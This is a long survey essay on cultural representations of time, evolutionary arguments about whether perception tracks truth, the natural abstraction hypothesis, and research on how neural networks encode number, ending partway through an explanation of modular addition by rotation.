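In Aymara, a language of the Andes, the word for the past also means "front", and the word for the future also means "back". This is weak evidence about how speakers think. English "before" once meant "in front of", but that doesn't show that English speakers face the past. The word places an earlier event in front of a later one, like people in a queue, without indicating where the speaker stands.

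In *With the Future Behind Them* (2006), Núñez and Eve Sweetser studied gestures as well as words. They had 20 hours of videotaped conversation with 30 Aymara volunteers, according to Miller (2006), in *Language and Time*. Speakers gestured forwards when they talked about the past and backwards when they talked about the future. Younger speakers who were fluent in Spanish tended to gesture the Spanish way, with the future in front. The Aymara probably place the past in front because it is known, like what they can see, and the future behind because it is unknown, like what they can't see. They may not be unique, since *Time Points* cites a report of a similar pattern among Vietnamese speakers.

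In 2012, Núñez, Cooperrider and colleagues reported that Yupno speakers in Papua New Guinea pointed downhill for the past and uphill for the future. The researchers had asked people to explain common expressions about time, without mentioning gestures, and had changed the direction each person faced. Scientific American's *How We Make Sense of Time* shows one man gesturing behind himself for "yesterday" when he faces uphill and in front of himself when he faces downhill.

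These first results suggested that the past lay towards the mouth of the Yupno river and the future towards its source. Cooperrider, Slotta and Núñez revised this in *The ups and downs of space and time* (2022), after analysing ten interviews with 14 adults in three villages. Speakers seemed to use whichever slope was most noticeable from where they sat. One man pointed so steeply upwards for "later" that his hand left the video frame, although the valley in front of him rises gently. Indoors, Yupno speakers place the past towards the door, which they treat as the downhill end of the house even when the floor is level.

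Members of Pormpuraaw, an Aboriginal community in northern Australia, arrange time by compass direction, from east to west, as Lera Boroditsky and Alice Gaby described in *Remembrances of Times East* (2010). According to Science News' *Aboriginal time runs east to west*, the researchers tested 14 people from Pormpuraaw and 14 Stanford students. In one task, each person put shuffled sets of four cards in order, such as pictures of a man at different ages. In another, the experimenter placed a marker on the ground for today, and the participant added markers for yesterday and tomorrow. Halfway through each task, participants turned to face a different direction.

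The students always arranged the cards in time order from left to right. Most people from Pormpuraaw arranged them from east to west, so someone facing south laid the cards from left to right, someone facing north laid them from right to left, and someone facing east laid them towards their body. Before this study, cognitive scientists had assumed that people always lay out time relative to their own bodies.

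It is debatable how much these layouts reveal about ordinary thought. Bender and colleagues warn that such tasks will produce spatial representations of time whether or not people normally use them, because a hand has to point somewhere and cards have to lie somewhere. The task also affects which layout people choose. English speakers mostly gesture from left to right when they gesture spontaneously while talking about time, but they use the front-back axis much more often when asked to gesture deliberately about the past and future.

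However, the demands of the task don't explain why members of a community agree on an unusual direction, and members of some communities don't agree on one. *Spatialization of Time in Mian* (Fedden and Boroditsky, 2012) reports that some speakers of Mian, a language of Papua New Guinea, arranged time from left to right, some towards the body, and others along a roughly east-west axis in either direction. People with more schooling made more left-to-right arrangements.

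### Does language set the direction?

The Pormpuraaw results might come from language, since many people there constantly use compass terms, or from living outdoors, where people see the sun cross the sky from east to west. Gaby (2012), in *The Thaayorre think of Time Like They Talk of Space*, tried to separate these explanations by comparing ethnic Thaayorre people in the community. Six spoke both English and Kuuk Thaayorre, a local language with dozens of compass terms, and three spoke only English. The groups were similar in age, education and employment, and everyone could read.

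The English-only speakers laid out every set of cards from left to right. The bilingual speakers varied, but mostly worked from east to west. Both groups see the sun move from east to west, so the sun's path alone can't explain the difference. Kuuk Thaayorre has no expressions that place the past in the east, just as English has none that place it on the left. Gaby concludes that how people lay out time follows from how they talk about space rather than how they talk about time.

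Her comparison is better designed than most, but it included only nine people. She also acknowledges that the English-only speakers may have absorbed less of Thaayorre culture. She counts this as an effect of language, because cultural knowledge would have to be passed on through language, but her claim is then about much more than compass terms.

An earlier dispute over Mandarin is also a reason for caution. Mandarin speakers can call last month "the up month" and next month "the down month", though they also use front and back for time. In 2001 Boroditsky reported that this habit affected their thinking even when they were using English. Participants first judged a sentence about a picture of one object either ahead of or above another. They then decided whether a statement such as "March comes earlier than April" was true. Mandarin speakers answered faster after the vertical pictures,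 and English speakers after the horizontal ones. The result became a standard example of language shaping thought.

In 2007 David January and Edward Kako reported six failed attempts to reproduce the finding with English speakers. Jenn-Yeu Chen also failed to reproduce it in four experiments that compared Chinese and English speakers. He estimated that Chinese speakers use horizontal expressions for time more often than vertical ones, which undermined the reason for expecting them to habitually think about time vertically.

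Boroditsky and two colleagues answered in 2011 with a different task. People saw two pictures one after the other and pressed a key to say whether the second showed an earlier or a later moment. When the keys were one above the other, Mandarin speakers were faster if the upper key meant "earlier", while English speakers showed no such preference. The original experiment's conclusion may therefore be partly right, although the experiment itself is poor evidence. The cause may be writing rather than speech. Chinese was traditionally written from top to bottom, and Gaby cites research in which people with the same language and culture laid out time differently depending on the direction of their writing.

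### Claims that a people lack time

The best-known claim that some people represent time differently comes from Whorf, who wrote in the 1930s that Hopi, a language of Arizona, had no words or grammatical forms that refer directly to what English speakers call time. He had learned most of his Hopi from one speaker who lived in New York. In 1983 the linguist Ekkehart Malotki published *Hopi Time*, a book of more than 600 pages based on years of work with Hopi speakers. He documented words for days, months and seasons, ways of counting them, a calendar based on where the sun rises, and many spatial expressions for time. According to Núñez and Cooperrider, these include expressions that describe the past as "back in time", as in English.

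Whorf's defenders reply that he was making a subtler point, that English speakers talk of "ten days" as if days could stand in a row like ten men, and that Hopi speakers do not. That version is more plausible, though Malotki's examples count against it too. Both versions require showing that a language lacks something, which takes far more evidence than showing that it is present. One speaker can establish that an expression exists, but a linguist may never hear it because they didn't ask in the right way.

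The same difficulty arises with the Amondawa, a small Amazonian people who had little contact with outsiders until 1986. In 2011 Chris Sinha, Vera da Silva Sinha and colleagues reported that the Amondawa language has no expressions like "the coming summer" that describe time as movement through space. It also has no word for time in general, and people take new names as they enter new stages of life instead of counting their years. The researchers did not claim that the Amondawa cannot think about time, and they reported that those who learn Portuguese easily pick up its spatial expressions for time.

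Núñez and Cooperrider object that the Amondawa word for "here" also means "now", which links space and time. They also doubt whether arrangement tasks suit people who seldom use charts or calendars, so a muddled result may reflect the materials rather than the lack of a shared layout. The Thaayorre language has no metaphors for time as space, yet most Thaayorre laid out cards from east to west, so the lack of such metaphors is weak evidence about how speakers picture time.

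In *Event-Based Time in Three Indigenous Amazonian and Xinguan Cultures and Languages*, Da Silva Sinha (2019) extended the work to the Awetý, who have 20 number words, and to the Kamaiurá and Huni Kuĩ. Twenty people in each community answered questions and did tasks, and native-speaking linguists helped collect and check the answers. None of the three languages has a word for time, week or year. People name parts of the day after the sun's position, the light or a usual activity. For example, an Awetý speaker can refer to the time of coming back from the field even if nobody went to the field that day.

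To test whether people would describe time as movement, the researchers moved a doll towards a piece of paper representing the rainy season, or moved the paper towards the doll. Awetý speakers rejected the task as meaningless. When asked where the past is, Awetý and Kamaiurá speakers said it was in their eyes, because they see memories. Huni Kuĩ speakers placed the past in the heart and the future in the head. Da Silva Sinha found no timeline in any of the communities. But a direct question about where the past is might puzzle anyone, and she did not systematically analyse spontaneous gestures, the kind of evidence that had revealed the Aymara and Yupno layouts of time. Better evidence comes from the Yucatec Maya, whose speech and gestures do not place the past and future in opposite directions, according to *No Metaphorical Timeline in Gesture and Cognition Among Yucatec Mayas*.

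The evidence against fixed units is stronger, but the reports differ in detail. Da Silva Sinha and colleagues wrote in 2026 that Awetý has no word for month and that they had found no evidence of people counting periods of time. The 2019 study reported that all three languages had a word for a lunar month, and that people might say "three moons" to mean roughly three. The Awetý could count the days of a week if they wanted to, so number words are not enough to produce a calendar, though they may be necessary for one.

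Before a fishing trip, an Awetý or Kamaiurá leader estimates how long the catch will take and ties knots in a string. The group unties one knot each day to keep track of the trip. Nobody counts the knots beforehand or has to say how many days the trip will last.

### What no study has found

The leader who ties the string must judge duration, and the fishers must know which days have passed. No study has found a people who cannot do these things. Whorf himself said the Hopi had a feeling of duration and a sense of things "getting later". In Pormpuraaw, people who laid the cards from east to west and people who laid them from left to right agreed about which picture came first. People do not seem to need special words to understand order. Cooperrider and colleagues report that Yupno speakers can say that one event came after another but apparently have no matching way to say that it came before.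 They also report that many languages have neither kind of expression.

This is good evidence that all human communities order events and judge duration, although few of these researchers set out to test either ability. The researchers did not measure how accurately people in different cultures judge, say, half an hour, so these abilities could still differ in degree.

Fieldwork can't establish Kant's stronger claim, that humans can experience things only in time and that this form of experience comes from the mind. Finding no exception doesn't show that one is impossible, as Kant argued about geometry. Each community could also have learned about order from the events around it, and people may have inherited their sense of duration from other animals.

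Some of the fieldwork may even count against Kant. He wrote that different times are parts of one and the same time, whereas da Silva Sinha argues that the idea of time apart from events is a cultural invention. Kant could answer that people can experience events in a single time without having a concept of it. This answer requires only that the Awetý relate events to one another and to the moment of speaking, which they do.

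In the second edition of the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant wrote that we can represent time to ourselves only through the image of a line as we draw it. If the Awetý and the Yucatec Maya really do not represent time as a line, his claim is not true of everyone who can tell yesterday from tomorrow. But Kant connected the line with knowing time as something measurable, so he may have been describing only people who measure time in units, which the Awetý traditionally do not do.

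## Would any learner in our world arrive at the same categories?

People everywhere can compare quantities roughly and tell which of two events came first. One explanation is that the world contains quantities and sequences, and any learner would eventually notice them. Another is that all people have the same kind of body and similar needs, and would share categories that suited those needs even if the categories matched nothing in the world. Studies of humans can't separate these explanations, because every participant has a human body. Some theorists have therefore used mathematics to ask what evolution or learning would produce in any creature.

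### Perception as an interface

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues defend a radical version of the view that categories reflect needs. According to their *interface theory of perception*, what people perceive is like icons on a computer desktop. A blue folder icon helps someone find a file, but the file is neither blue nor shaped like a folder. Hoffman argues that colours, objects and even space and time may likewise help us survive without resembling what is really there.

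The argument starts from the fact that more of a resource is often not better. An animal can't survive on too little salt or too much. Suppose pools contain salt in six equally common doses, only doses 3 and 4 are safe, and an animal's sensor has two signals. If the signals mean "little" (doses 1 to 3) and "much" (doses 4 to 6), each covers one safe dose and two deadly ones. An animal choosing between two random pools will then pick a safe one a third of the time, the same as it would without the sensor.

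If a sensor signals "safe" for doses 3 and 4 and "unsafe" for all others, the animal finds a safe pool whenever there is one, which is five times in nine. Moving the border of the "little or much" sensor so that "little" covers doses 1 to 4 raises the animal's success with that sensor to only four times in nine. But the "safe or unsafe" sensor gives the same signal for doses 1 and 6, so the animal can't use it to tell which of two such pools is saltier.

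### The fitness-beats-truth theorem

Prakash, Stephens, Hoffman and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*. The theorem compares two ways of using the same sensor. It assumes an animal that knows how common each state of the world is, how likely each state is to cause each signal, and how much each state is worth to its survival. The animal must choose between territories based on the signals they cause.

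An animal with the *truth strategy* works out the most probable state behind each signal, and picks the signal whose most probable state is worth most. An animal with the *fitness-only strategy* averages the payoffs of all the states that could have caused a signal, weighted by their probability, and picks the signal with the highest average. Prakash and colleagues give an example with three foods and two signals, which works out as follows over 28 typical encounters:

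| Food | Payoff | Encounters causing signal A | Encounters causing signal B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 20 | 1 | 3 |
| Medium | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Poor | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Average payoff | | 5 | 6.6 |

Signal A most probably means medium food and signal B most probably means poor food, so the truth strategy picks A and earns 5 on average. The fitness-only strategy picks B and earns 6.6 on average, because B is more likely than A to mean rich food. If the two strategies competed in a large population, the truth strategy would die out.

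The fitness-only strategy can never choose a signal with a lower average payoff, since it chooses the one with the highest. It may fail to win outright only when both strategies favour the same signal. For a sensor with *n* signals, Prakash and colleagues put the probability of this at 2/(*n* − 1), across all possible payoffs and all possible frequencies of the states. The probability that the fitness-only strategy strictly dominates is therefore at least:

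1 − 2/(*n* − 1) = (*n* − 3)/(*n* − 1)

With 4 signals the bound is a third, with 11 it is 80%, and with 101 it is 98%. With 2 or 3 signals it is zero or less, which is uninformative. The calculation also works out agreement between the strategies by counting possible pairs of choices, although both strategies use the same information. The bound can't hold in every world, because if each signal had only one possible cause, the best guess would always be right and the two strategies would always agree, however many signals there were.

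The theorem supports the interface theory less than its name suggests. The fitness-only strategy, as defined, also uses the probabilities of states of the world. It differs from the truth strategy in weighing all the possible states instead of acting on the most likely one. Similarly, a doctor who treats every patient for the most likely disease will do worse than one who also allows for a rarer, deadlier disease, but this doesn't mean the more careful doctor is out of touch with reality.

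Prakash and colleagues reply that they put both strategies in one framework only to compare them. In their view, perception involves inference within the animal's own space of representations, which need not share any structure with the world. That may be true, but the theorem doesn't establish it.

### Animals with more than one goal

The salt example also depends on the animal having only one use for the sensor. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, imagine a frog whose eggs need moderately salty water but whose food lives in fresh water. A sensor for "good for eggs" gives the same signal for very fresh and very salty pools, so a hungry frog can't use it to find fresh water. A sensor that tracks the amount of salt is less suited to either task alone but can serve both.

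The researchers tested this by simulating 1,000 agents that chose among resources in 11 possible amounts. Each agent had a sensor that assigned one of two colours to each amount. These assignments were random at first and did not change with the agent's task. In each of 100 rounds, the agent worked out which colour was worth more for the current task and picked a resource of that colour. Agents that gathered more left more offspring, whose sensors occasionally mutated. The researchers called a sensor *veridical*, or accurate, if one colour covered the smaller amounts and the other the larger ones. Only about 1% of possible sensors are veridical.

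With a single task, accurate sensors dominated in only 8% of the simulations after 1,500 generations. That share rose to 12% with 5 tasks, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000. Most of the winning sensors split the range near the middle, where a two-colour signal conveys the most information. With just two tasks whose payoffs barely overlapped, accurate sensors won every time.

These agents all chose by average payoff, as in the fitness-only strategy, so the result doesn't contradict the theorem. It shows that an animal can choose entirely by payoff and still evolve an accurate sensor.

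The result depends on perception staying the same when goals change. If pools looked different to an animal when it was hungry than when it was ready to lay eggs, it could switch between two interfaces. Berke and colleagues point out that the Müller-Lyer illusion persists after people measure the lines, but they acknowledge that psychologists still dispute how far goals and knowledge can alter perception. Berke and colleagues also assume that resources really come in ordered amounts and that similar amounts have similar payoffs. An interface theorist could object that these assumptions take for granted the structure whose reality is in question.

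### Payoffs that depend on more than one cue

In *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* (2019), Manolo Martínez accepts that payoffs often rise and then fall as a quantity increases, but he disputes the assumption that a single cue determines the payoff. For example, some bark beetles choose a tree by both its odour and the colour of its bark, and neither is enough alone.

In Martínez's model, the best odour level is low for dark trees and high for light ones. The beetle's sense of smell, which has four signals, doesn't detect which kind of tree it is facing, but another part of the beetle does. The beetle did best when the signals kept the odour levels in order, so that it could look for the weakest odour among dark trees and the strongest among light ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, this arrangement scored 0.66, compared with 0.44 for the best interface he considered. Interfaces did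 better only when the two best odour levels were close together.

The size of the gap is partly due to how he set up the comparison. The beetle uses bark colour to interpret the accurate signals but ignores it when using the interface signals, so with the accurate signals it has a better decision rule as well as a different sensor. The general point is still plausible. When a sense lacks some of the information needed to determine what is useful, an animal may do better if that sense signals what is there.

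The psychologist Barton Anderson made a related objection in 2015, which Dalla Riva (2026) recounts in *Between Interface and Truth*. An animal that must keep its salt level steady needs to know whether it has too much or too little. A sensor that detects only whether the level is safe can show that something is wrong but not what to do about it.

### Accuracy relative to a set of tasks

Dalla Riva's preprint gives a general rule that covers both the original simulations and the replies. Suppose a system uses one fixed sensor for many tasks, and let *f*(*a*) be the value of state *a* for a given task. If the sensor gives the same signal for states *a* and *b*, the cost increases with the average squared difference between their values, taken over all the tasks:

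*σ*²(*a*, *b*) = average of (*f*(*a*) − *f*(*b*))²

For an animal that only needs a safe pool, doses 1 and 6 both have the value 0, so it loses nothing by merging them. Suppose that half of the animal's tasks are now to find food that lives only in doses 1 and 2. In those tasks, dose 1 has the value 1 and dose 6 has the value 0. The average squared difference across all tasks is then ½, and the animal does worse if it merges them. Doses 1 and 2 still have equal values in every task, so the animal can go on treating them as the same.

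According to Dalla Riva, selection therefore favours the distinctions that an animal's tasks require, as far as the number of available signals allows. More varied tasks can require more distinctions, but never fewer. This explains why accurate sensors spread in Berke's simulations, but it doesn't imply that every creature will end up with the same categories. Two species can both perceive their surroundings accurately and still draw different distinctions because their tasks differ.

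The rule leaves open whether states of the world resemble our perceptions of them. Edelman (2014), in *Varieties of perceptual truth and their possible evolutionary roots*, accepts that percepts need not resemble objects, but argues that they can accurately represent relations between objects and that evolution should favour this. An animal might perceive saltiness as a taste, a colour or a hum and still be right about which of two pools is saltier. Learners could then agree on how things rank even if their experiences had nothing else in common.

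### The natural abstraction hypothesis

A more optimistic argument starts from prediction instead of survival. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth proposed the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* divides into claims about the world and about learners. The claim about the world is that, for most systems, a short summary contains everything relevant to what happens far away from them. For example, a kettle holds an enormous number of molecules, but someone across the kitchen needs little more than the water's temperature and volume to predict when the tea will be ready. The claim about learners is that many different kinds of learners will discover roughly the same summaries, and that these summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use.

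If the hypothesis is true, concepts such as temperature are universal in the strong sense that any learner in our world would tend to acquire them. AI systems would also be easier to align with human intentions, because people and machines would mean roughly the same things by their concepts.

*Natural latents* are an attempt to say exactly which summaries should have this property. A *latent* is a variable that a learner doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider a system with two observable parts, *X₁* and *X₂*. A latent *Λ* is natural if it meets two conditions:

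*P*(*X₁*, *X₂* | *Λ*) = *P*(*X₁* | *Λ*) · *P*(*X₂* | *Λ*)

*H*(*Λ* | *X₁*) ≤ *ε* and *H*(*Λ* | *X₂*) ≤ *ε*

The first condition, *mediation*, means that once the learner knows *Λ*, neither part gives any more information about the other. The second condition, *redundancy*, means that either part alone is enough to work out *Λ* almost exactly. *H*, the uncertainty in bits that remains about *Λ* after the learner has seen one part, must be no more than a small number *ε*. Temperature is the standard example. Two well-separated portions of gas in a sealed container have the same temperature, so the learner can measure it from either one. Once the learner knows the temperature, the molecules in one portion give almost no information about those in the other.

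### A coin flipped 1,000 times

An observer flips a coin with an unknown bias 1,000 times, and the two parts are the first 500 flips and the last 500. If the first half contains 300 heads, she should expect about 300 in the second half, so the halves are not independent. But if she knew that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, she would learn nothing more about the second half from seeing the first. The bias therefore meets the mediation condition.

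It also roughly meets the redundancy condition, because she can estimate it from either half. With a bias of 60%, the numbers of heads in the two halves will differ by no more than about 30 in 95% of cases. Other variables fail at least one of the conditions:

| Variable | Makes the halves independent? | Recoverable from either half? |
|---|---|---|
| The coin's bias | Yes | Yes, approximately |
| Whether the coin favours heads or tails | No | Yes, unless the coin is nearly fair |
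| The full record of the first 500 flips | Yes | No, only from the first half |
| The result of the first flip | No | No, only from the first half |

If we know only that the coin favours heads, the halves are still not independent, because seeing 450 heads in the first half would raise the number we expect in the second. Knowing the full record of the first half makes them independent, but only because we then have nothing left to learn from that half.

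If each flip counted as a separate part, the bias would fail the redundancy condition, because a single flip provides very little information about it.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that any variable that meets the mediation condition determines any variable that meets the redundancy condition. Their numerical example uses two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin, with every bias equally likely beforehand. Someone who sees the second batch has, on average, only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first, compared with 1 bit for the outcome of a fair flip. The theorem implies that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side that was. Most of the uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair.

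### What the translation theorem guarantees

Suppose two learners, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about both halves of the flips, and each has latents that make the halves independent. If Alice's latent is natural, she can calculate it from Bob's latents, whatever they are. Alice might think in percentages and Bob in odds, so that her 60% is his 3 to 2. Bob might even have memorised the first 500 flips without thinking of a bias, and Alice could still estimate the bias from his record.

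The guarantee holds only for natural latents, because Bob may use the full record of either the first half or the second as his latent. If Alice's latent can be calculated from whichever he uses, it must be recoverable from each half alone, which is the redundancy condition. When both latents are natural, each determines the other, so they carry essentially the same information.

The theorem doesn't show that most human concepts are natural latents, or even that every system has one. A gardener calls a plant a weed if it grows where she doesn't want it, which can't be learned from any part of the plant alone. Many social and practical concepts may be similar. Wentworth expects most human concepts to qualify, but that is an empirical prediction and needs its own evidence.

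The theorem also doesn't rule out Bob having other concepts. His record of 500 flips contains far more information than the bias, and some of it may matter to him. A reader commenting on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* distinguishes the claim that an abstraction is useful from the claim that it is unique. Competing scientific theories of the same phenomenon, for example, can all be useful. A machine could therefore have every concept that people have and many more.

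Even when a translation exists, it may be hard to find. The theorem shows only that Bob's latents contain enough information to calculate Alice's concept, so he may never use it. But Wentworth and Lorell give a reason to expect learners to use natural latents. A natural latent contains the least information needed to account for the connection between the parts, so a learner with limited capacity has an incentive to store it and discard the rest. They present this as an intuition, not as part of the proof.

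For this question, the most restrictive assumption is that Alice and Bob predict the same observations and divide them into the same parts. A creature that senses only chemicals in water doesn't predict what people see, so the theorem doesn't show whether its concepts would translate into ours. The theorem also doesn't address Kant's doubts about the intuitions of other thinking beings, because it assumes that both learners share some observations.

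### What the arguments predict for machines

The two theorems are compatible because they apply to different kinds of learner. An animal that distinguishes only safe pools from unsafe ones can't predict which pool will leave more salt behind when it dries. A chemist can, so the two make different predictions and the translation theorem doesn't apply to them. Dalla Riva's rule suggests how a learner might progress from the animal's distinctions to the chemist's. Each new task may require new distinctions, and a learner that has to predict nearly everything about the pools will need nearly every distinction.

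The interface argument predicts that a machine trained for one narrow purpose will put situations in the same category when the difference between them doesn't affect its reward. An alarm that only has to sound when an aquarium's salt level is unsafe can treat too much salt and too little alike, but a controller that has to correct the level must tell them apart. Both systems could work perfectly on the same aquarium with different categories, and neither would need a human concept of saltiness.

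The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that systems trained to predict varied data will share many categories, even if they are built differently. For example, something like temperature should be recoverable from any system that predicts the behavior of gases well, even if it was never taught the word. The hypothesis would be easiest to test on systems that learned from physical measurements, since language models may agree with people or with one another because they learned from human text.

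Researchers could help separate the effect of the world from the effect of needs by training networks on the same physical recordings but giving some networks one task and others hundreds. If the networks with many tasks developed similar categories even when their tasks differed, that would favour the natural abstraction hypothesis. If their categories still depended on their particular tasks, the interface theorists would be right about the role of needs, even if they were wrong that perception hides the world.

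## How do neural networks represent number, space and time?

Number, space and time are convenient for testing the natural abstraction hypothesis because researchers can compare a network's internal activity with known correct answers, such as how many dots a picture contains or where Lisbon is. A match can still mislead, because the network may carry the information without using it, or may have picked up the structure from human descriptions instead of from the world.

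### Units tuned to number

Some neurons in a monkey's brain respond most strongly to a particular number of items, for example more to four dots than to three or five. In *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019) looked for similar units in a network trained only to name the main object in a photograph. They showed it 336 pictures of between 1 and 30 dots. Of the 37,632 units in its final feature layer, 3,601 responded to the number of dots without responding significantly to changes in their size, spacing or shape. Units that preferred larger numbers were tuned more broadly, as in the approximate number system.

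Nasr and colleagues then fed the activity of these units into a second, smaller network and trained it to decide whether two pictures had the same number of dots. It was right 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The units' activity therefore carried information about number, but only the second network had to judge it. The result doesn't show that the first network used these units to recognise objects.

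In 2021 Gwangsu Kim and colleagues found units tuned to particular numbers in untrained networks with random weights. KAIST Breakthroughs' *Emergence of number sense in untrained neural networks* (2021) explains that the tuning came from combining units in earlier layers whose activity only rises or only falls as the number grows. Suppose that, for one to five dots, one unit's activity is 1, 2, 3, 3, 3 and another's is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1. A later unit that adds them gets 4, 5, 6, 5, 4, so it responds most to three dots. With thousands of random combinations, some will peak at each number.

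If that is right, this kind of number tuning comes from the network's wiring, not from the world or human descriptions. But wiring alone may only be enough for simple pictures. According to *Visual number sense for real-world scenes shared by deep neural networks*, the coding of number in real scenes depended on training with images, perhaps because a network must first separate the objects from the background.

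Zhang and Wu (2020) argue in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* that the finding of tuned units is a statistical mistake. Nasr's team had used seven pictures for each combination of number and picture type. In a similar network, the share of tuned units fell from 9.6% to about 2% with 20 pictures and to zero with 80. Zhang and Wu also found that 12.8% of the units in an untrained network passed the original test. They thought this result was absurd, although Kim's team regarded it as a discovery.

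The number of tuned units can fall to zero even if units still carry a lot of information about number. To count as tuned, a unit had to show no significant response to dot size and the other visual features, and using more pictures makes even a tiny response of that kind easier to detect. But when Zhang and Wu trained a network specifically to name the number of dots, about 60% of its units passed this test with 100 pictures per combination. These results suggest that object-recognition networks contain rough information about number mixed with information about size, and few if any units that track number alone.

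Training the network on number didn't give it a general concept of number either. It was right 95.6% of the time on pictures like those it had trained on, but only 64.2% of the time when the dots varied 50% more in size. It remained accurate for up to four dots.

Mistry, Strock and colleagues (2023), in *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations*, tested whether units spontaneously tuned to number serve as a foundation for later learning. They trained a network that already recognised objects to name the number of dots, from one to nine. Its accuracy rose from 13.1%, barely above chance, to 99.6%. Only 2.9% of the selectively tuned units in the last layer kept their preferred number. The network did not need these units for the task, since switching them off did not reduce its accuracy, while switching off all the others did.

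### Comparing a network's training with childhood

Wang and Varma (2026), in *Computer Vision Modeling of the Development of Geometric and Numerical Concepts*, trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on 1.28 million labelled photographs and saved a copy of the network after each of the 90 passes through the photographs. They tested every copy with the odd-one-out drawings that Dehaene's team had shown to the Mundurukú. They took the network's choice to be the drawing whose embedding was least similar to those of the other five.

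The comparison data came from 400 Western participants aged 6 to 51, and Wang and Varma treated two training passes as one year of life. Accuracy rose with age and with training, and the two curves correlated at 0.50, though people did much better throughout. This is weak evidence of a common course of development, because almost any two curves that rise and then level off will correlate, and the rate of two passes per year has no basis in how children develop.

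The network improved at Euclidean geometry (such as points lying on a line), geometrical figures, distances and topology (such as whether a shape has a hole), but hardly improved at symmetry, mirror images or transformations such as rotation. Wang and Varma suggest that the concepts it hardly improved at may be inborn in people or need teaching. The result for mirror images may have a simpler explanation. The training program randomly flipped photographs from left to right without changing their labels, which pushes a network to ignore exactly the difference the drawings test. The Mundurukú also found mirror images hardest, but presumably for other reasons.

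In an earlier paper, *Computer Vision Models Show Human-Like Sensitivity to Geometric and Topological Concepts* (2025), Wang and Varma compared eight image networks. The two best chose the right drawing 47% and 49% of the time, compared with 38% for American children aged 3 to 6, 65% for the Mundurukú and 85% for Western adults. Three networks that had learned to match pictures with captions scored between 24% and 38%, despite training on far more images. So the language in captions doesn't seem to be the source of the geometric sensitivity, although these networks differed from the others in more than their captions.

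To study number, Wang and Varma gave ResNet-50 pictures of one to nine items at different points in its training and measured how similar its embeddings were. People take longer to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are close together. If similar embeddings correspond to slow answers, the network's embeddings for 8 and 9 should be more similar than those for 1 and 9. The correlation between similarity and numerical distance strengthened from 0.15 after the first training pass to 0.80 after the last. A related measure based on the ratio of the two numbers improved from 0.14 to 0.90. The tendency for larger numbers to be harder to tell apart stayed weak.

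Pictures that differ only in number are difficult to draw. If nine circles cover the same total area as one, their outlines are three times as long in total, so a network could respond to outline length instead of number. If the total outline length is the same, the nine circles cover only a ninth of the area, so the network could respond to area. Wang and Varma therefore also used pictures that mixed shapes and sizes, and clip art from the web. The effects were weakest in these pictures, which were the most varied.

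Wang and Varma conclude that visual experience may give a learner a number line "for free", which would weaken the case for an inborn one. Their result shows that such a representation can arise without number words, since the labels named objects, but not that children acquire theirs this way. The faint effects after one pass may be compatible with Kim's findings in untrained networks, because Kim's team selected the tuned units, while Wang and Varma compared whole embeddings, in which a few tuned units might make little difference. Nobody altered the number information in ResNet-50, so it is unknown whether the network uses it.

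### Numbers in language models

Language models encounter numbers as words and digits. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) examines how four of these models encode the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences for tasks about quantities, comparisons, sums, order and properties such as being odd. The models ranged from the older BERT and GPT-2 to a version of Qwen2.5 specialised for mathematics. In most tasks, numbers close in size had similar embeddings. Different tasks used largely separate parts of the embedding space, but the pattern of distances between the numbers was nearly the same across tasks.

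In the mathematical model, Hu and colleagues found one direction that separated small numbers from large ones and another that separated odd from even. The two were almost at right angles, at 88.8 degrees, so a number's position along one doesn't predict its position along the other. The angle between the size direction and the direction separating primes from composites was only 68.8 degrees.

This pattern largely follows from the numbers they chose. The odd numbers from 1 to 9 average 5, and so do the even ones, so knowing that a number is odd doesn't help you guess its size. The primes (2, 3, 5 and 7) average 4.25, while the composites (4, 6, 8 and 9) average 6.75. A network that encoded these facts accurately would probably have similar angles, whether it learned from text or some other way.

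The structure these models learned came only from text, but that doesn't make it arbitrary, since people write about eight and nine in similar ways partly because eight things and nine things are alike. Hu and colleagues didn't alter the models' activity, so their study can't show whether the models use these directions to calculate.

### Addition by rotation

Researchers have worked out much of how a network does one kind of arithmetic. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, as on a clock with 113 hours.

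On an ordinary 12-hour dial, for example, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. Adding five hours to nine o'clock means adding these angles, which gives 420 degrees. That is one full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock.

The network doesn't hold an angle as a single number. It represents the angle *α* by two coordinates, cos *α* and sin *α*, which give a point on a circle. Adding the coordinates of two points doesn't add their angles, so the network relies on the identities for the sum of two angles:

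cos(*α* + *β*) = cos *α* · cos *β* − sin *α* · sin *β*

sin(*α* + *β*) = sin *α* · cos *β* + cos *α* · sin *β*

For 9, the cosine is 0 and the sine is −1. For 5, they are −0.87 and 0.5. The first identity gives 0 · (−0.87) − (−1) · 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) · (−0.87) + 0 · 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees.

To choose an answer, the network scores every candidate by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. On the 12-hour dial, if the sum is 2, then 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1. With 113 hours, the neighbours would score 0.998, almost as high as the right answer. To separate them more clearly, the network uses several dials that turn at different speeds, and only the right answer scores 1 on all of them. On a dial where each step moves the hand 41/113 of a full turn, or about 131 degrees, the neighbours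 score −0.65.

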